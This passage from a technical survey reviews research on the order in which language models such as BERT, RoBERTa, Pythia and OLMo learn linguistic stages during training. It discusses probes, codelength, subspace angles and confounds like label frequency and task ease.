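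To study the order in which a model learns the stages, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from different points in training. They train a new probe on each checkpoint and compare the scores. As with comparisons across layers, this can show that one stage comes before another, but not that the later stage depends on the earlier one.

### Early studies

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, followed a two-layer LSTM through 50 passes over a collection of Wikipedia text. Probe scores hardly changed while the model itself improved a lot, so they used another measure. They trained separate networks to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic class or its topic (the article it came from), and measured how similar the language model's vectors were to theirs. If the columns of *A* and *B* are the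 two networks' vectors for the same words, the method looks for the directions *w* and *v* along which they correlate best:

$$\rho = \max_{w,\,v} \frac{\langle w^\top A,\; v^\top B\rangle}{\|w^\top A\|\;\|v^\top B\|}$$

It then repeats this for further directions. Even two language models that differed only in their random starting weights scored no more than about 0.64. In both LSTM layers, similarity was highest for parts of speech and lowest for topic, which also took the longest to stabilise. These results fit the idea that models learn grammar before meaning. They fit equally well with models learning to use nearby words before distant ones, because a word's part of speech depends mostly on its neighbours and its topic on the whole article.

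In Saphra and Lopez's model, the lower layer reached its final form slightly after the upper one. An earlier study of a five-layer LSTM had found that lower layers reach their final form first, which would make the order of learning follow the order of layers. Saphra and Lopez thought their much larger training set might explain the difference.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and probed 62 checkpoints. Their linguistic probes covered parts of speech, phrases, names and grammatical links. These probes reached 97 per cent of their best average score within the first 20 per cent of training, while most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of the training. The order was the same when they trained on only Wikipedia, only news or only stories, and on 4 to 36 gigabytes of text.

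The result is weak evidence about the order of the stages, because the model learned the linguistic tasks at similar speeds. The tests of facts don't show when the model learns relation extraction either, because completing sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in" requires recalling a fact, not extracting a relation from text. Hard coreference may come late. When Liu and colleagues trained the checkpoints further on pronouns like "they" in the city council example, performance took longer to level off than on any of their probes. But resolving those pronouns also requires common sense, and performance on a version of the test without further training fluctuated or got worse.

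The 97 per cent threshold also favours tasks with a high starting score. A task that ends at 90 crosses it at 87.3, which is 73 per cent of its total gain if it started at 80 and 96 per cent if it started at 20.

### Nine tasks in 290 versions of BERT

The most detailed study is *Subspace Chronicles*, by Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023). They started from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT-base models trained for 2 million steps from different random starting weights. Many tasks were already close to their final scores at the first trained checkpoint, step 20,000, so they trained 29 earlier checkpoints for each of five sets of starting weights. With the 29 public ones for each set, this gave 290 models. They probed each model on nine tasks, for a total of 2,610 runs.

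The tasks are parts of speech, names, coreference, dependency labels, semantic tags, topic, sentiment, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The name probe has to label every token with B, I or O, so unlike edge probing, it includes finding the names. The coreference task tests at most half of coreference resolution, because the probe has to mark words that corefer with something in the sentence but doesn't have to link them. In "Marie Curie said that she was tired", it should mark "Marie", "Curie" and "she".

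Each probe is linear and reads a learned mix of all the layers. Besides F1, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured codelength, a version of description length that also charges for sending the probe itself:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{x,\,y} \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels *y*, given the hidden states *x* and a probe with weights $\theta$. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, which grows as the distribution $\beta$ of its weights moves away from $\gamma$, a standard distribution that gives more probability to weights near zero. They divided the result by the codelength for the untrained model. If a task took 500 kilobits before training and 100 afterwards, its ratio would be 20 per cent.

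F1 rose steeply for most tasks between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which is within the first 0.5 per cent of training. After that the tasks diverged:

| Task | When F1 levelled off |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | By about step 10,000 |
| Dependency labels | Around step 100,000 |
| Coreferring words | Around step 100,000 |
| Names | Still rising after step 100,000 |

The model learns parts of speech first, as in the pipeline, but learns named entities last, after the coreference task. That task leaves out the linking step, which weakens this reversal as evidence against the pipeline order. The task's probe also scored above 60 on the untrained model, probably by memorising which words tend to corefer. Scores on a full coreference test might well have levelled off later.

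F1 also misses some of the learning. Codelength for parts of speech kept falling after F1 stopped rising, and codelength for coreference fell even though F1 rose little. The stages therefore overlap in time, much as they do across layers.

### Do the tasks share information?

A linear probe with one set of weights per label picks out a subspace, the part of the hidden states that it uses. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared subspaces by the angles between them. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the angles are

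$$\arccos(\sigma_i), \quad \text{where } \sigma_i \text{ are the singular values of } Q_A^\top Q_B$$

An angle of 0° means the probes share a direction, and 90° means the directions are unrelated. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, probe A uses the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and probe B uses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the angles are 0° and about 53°, which means the probes share one direction completely and the other partly.

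The subspaces for parts of speech and dependencies were very similar. The coreference subspace was also close to both at first, and the named-entity subspace overlapped more with parts of speech than with dependencies. The overlaps were clearest between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and weakened later.

Some of this pattern of overlaps must come from the words and labels, because the same pattern was present at step 0, when the model had learned nothing. For example, the part-of-speech tags include one for proper nouns, so a probe that detects proper nouns already finds many of the words that make up names. One might also expect such overlaps if the model built names and coreference on top of grammar.

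The angles also show that the subspace for a task differs between training runs. At the same step, models with different starting weights had subspaces for the same task that were more than 80° apart. The models may still have worked the same way, because two networks can represent the same information in different directions. Comparing subspaces by angle therefore only makes sense within one training run.

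### The layers settle late

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tracked each task's centre of gravity, the measure that Tenney and colleagues had used on the fully trained BERT. For all nine tasks, it moved into the lower half of the network between steps 100 and 1,000, then climbed until about step 10,000. The tasks' centres separated and stabilised only by about step 500,000. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues concluded that the pipeline pattern emerges "quite late", after a long period in which the tasks share layers.

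BERT learns most of the information that probes can detect long before that information reaches the layers where it ends up. At step 10,000, probes already score high on parts of speech, but information is distributed across the layers differently than in the final model.

It is less clear how closely the final arrangement resembles the classical pipeline. The tasks that moved furthest apart were topic, which moved to lower layers, and sentiment and inference between sentences, which moved to higher ones, but none of these is a classical stage. Grammar and the simpler semantic tasks ended up around the middle, and the probes for parts of speech, dependencies, names and coreference all drew on many layers. A centre of gravity near the middle may therefore reflect only how widely the weights are spread, as with relations in the original BERT study.

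### Checkpoints of larger models

Larger models are harder to study in this way because their first checkpoints often come too late. BERT had processed about 133 million tokens by step 10,000. The first OLMo-2-7B checkpoint in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, discussed below, is step 1,000, when the model had already processed about 5 billion tokens, nearly 40 times as many. Models of different sizes may not learn at the same rate per token, but Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probe scores for several larger models had levelled off by the earliest available checkpoint. Pythia is more useful here because its checkpoints, as listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), include steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512.

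Li and Subramani probed training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for inflection and lexical identity. Accuracy on inflection was high from the start and improved only slightly. Accuracy on lexical identity was highest early and then tended to fall, particularly in later layers, although selectivity slowly rose. They concluded that inflection stabilises early while the model keeps changing how it represents the word itself.

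The accuracy on inflection is poor evidence of early learning, though. The study's first Pythia checkpoint comes after a single training step, when the model can have learned almost nothing, so the probe must have recognised the words and memorised their inflections. Selectivity, which corrects for memorising, is much better evidence. It rose rapidly over the first few checkpoints and then stayed nearly level.

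*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) provides some evidence about names. It uses crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, to follow individual features through training. In Pythia-1B, the influential features at 1 and 4 billion tokens mostly detected suffixes, irregular plurals and similar patterns. By 286 billion tokens, they included a detector for names of several words. That detector's relative importance at the three checkpoints was 0.08, 0.15 and 0.77. OLMo-1B developed in a similar direction but kept more of its simple detectors. These results agree with the late improvement on names in BERT, but a few features with hand-written descriptions can't show when the model first recognised names.

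*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) studies relations by tracing how ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B look up facts stated in the prompt. Suppose a text gives facts about Curie and then about Einstein, followed by a question about one of them. The model could represent the question by the person's name or by whether the text mentioned that person first or second. If it uses names, switching the question from Curie to Einstein should change the hidden state in the same way when the text mentions Einstein first. At 5 billion tokens, the cosine between the changes for the two orders was 0.98, so the model was using names. It switched to order of mention early in training, before it could use that order to find the answer, and the layers involved settled last.

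The layers settle late, as they do in BERT, although this model is a much larger decoder and the task is different. But the question already specifies the relation, so the experiment doesn't show when a model learns to identify relations. It also doesn't compare relations with names or coreference in the same checkpoints.

All these results for larger models come from single training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes and finds training largely stable across runs. Researchers could use these models to check whether the stages appear in the same order each time.

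### Are frequent and easy labels learned first?

A model may learn parts of speech before names simply because parts of speech are easier. If the stage itself determined when learning happens, all the labels within a stage should improve at about the same time. In BERT they didn't, as the separate scores from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues show:

| Task | Levelled off early | Kept improving |
|---|---|---|
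| Parts of speech | Determiners, pronouns and most others | Nouns |
| Names | Times and numbers | People, organisations, events, products |
| Dependency labels | Links to function words | Clauses, modifiers, links to nouns |

Scores for most kinds of name stopped improving by about step 10,000, as did those for parts of speech, but scores for people and organisations kept improving long afterwards. Names therefore come late in the overall scores because of only some of the labels.

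The number of such labels can create an order by itself, because the F1 in this study is an average that counts every label equally. For example, two tasks might have five labels each, with four easy labels in the first task and one in the second. If the model scores 90 on every easy label and 0 on every hard one at step 5,000, the first task averages 72 and the second averages 18. By step 100,000, the model scores 90 on every label in both tasks. The second task seems to be learned much later, although the model learned the easy labels of both at the same time.

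Frequency explains part of the pattern, but the frequency of individual words explains the table better than the frequency of labels. Nouns are among the most common parts of speech, and people and organisations are among the most common types of name, but each of these categories has a huge number of members, most of them rare. During training, a model soon processes every English pronoun thousands of times, while new surnames keep appearing. In finished models, Li and Subramani found that probes did better on both frequent words and frequent inflections, and they acknowledged that difficulty could explain part of the difference between their two properties.

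Frequency explains the dependency labels less well. Scores for links between clauses levelled off only towards step 100,000, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the model was getting better at using distant context. If so, context length would affect when the model learns a label as well as which layers handle it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, provides a clearer case in which ease reverses the expected order. He probed OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps on pairs of sentences that differed in one respect:

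| What the probe had to distinguish | Readable from step |
|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral verbs ("betrayed", "greeted") | 1,000 |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 2,000 |
| Moral differences that depend on several words | 5,000 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 6,000 |

In Reblitz-Richardson's study, probes could detect three kinds of meaning earlier in training than grammar, probably because each probe reads the average of all the hidden states in a sentence. Replacing "greeted" with "betrayed" changes that average even if the model has learned nothing about either word, while swapping two neighbouring words changes it only if the model's vectors reflect word order. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the early results to how easily single words separate the sentences. The study has no probes for names or coreference, but it shows that the design of the test can determine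 which ability seems to come first.

A fairer test of the pipeline would compare labels from different stages that are equally frequent, depend on context equally far away and are equally easy to guess from the word alone. If models still learned parts of speech before names, and names before coreference, differences in difficulty would not be enough to explain the order.

Even then, the early stages might not help the later ones. Saphra and Lopez considered whether grammar might serve as a scaffold for meaning or delay it through "gradient starvation", in which frequent and unambiguous features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Researchers could test this by training a model while keeping part-of-speech information out of its hidden states. The model should learn semantic classes later or less well if grammar is a scaffold, and sooner if grammar delays them. Saphra and Lopez suggested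 a similar experiment but didn't run it.
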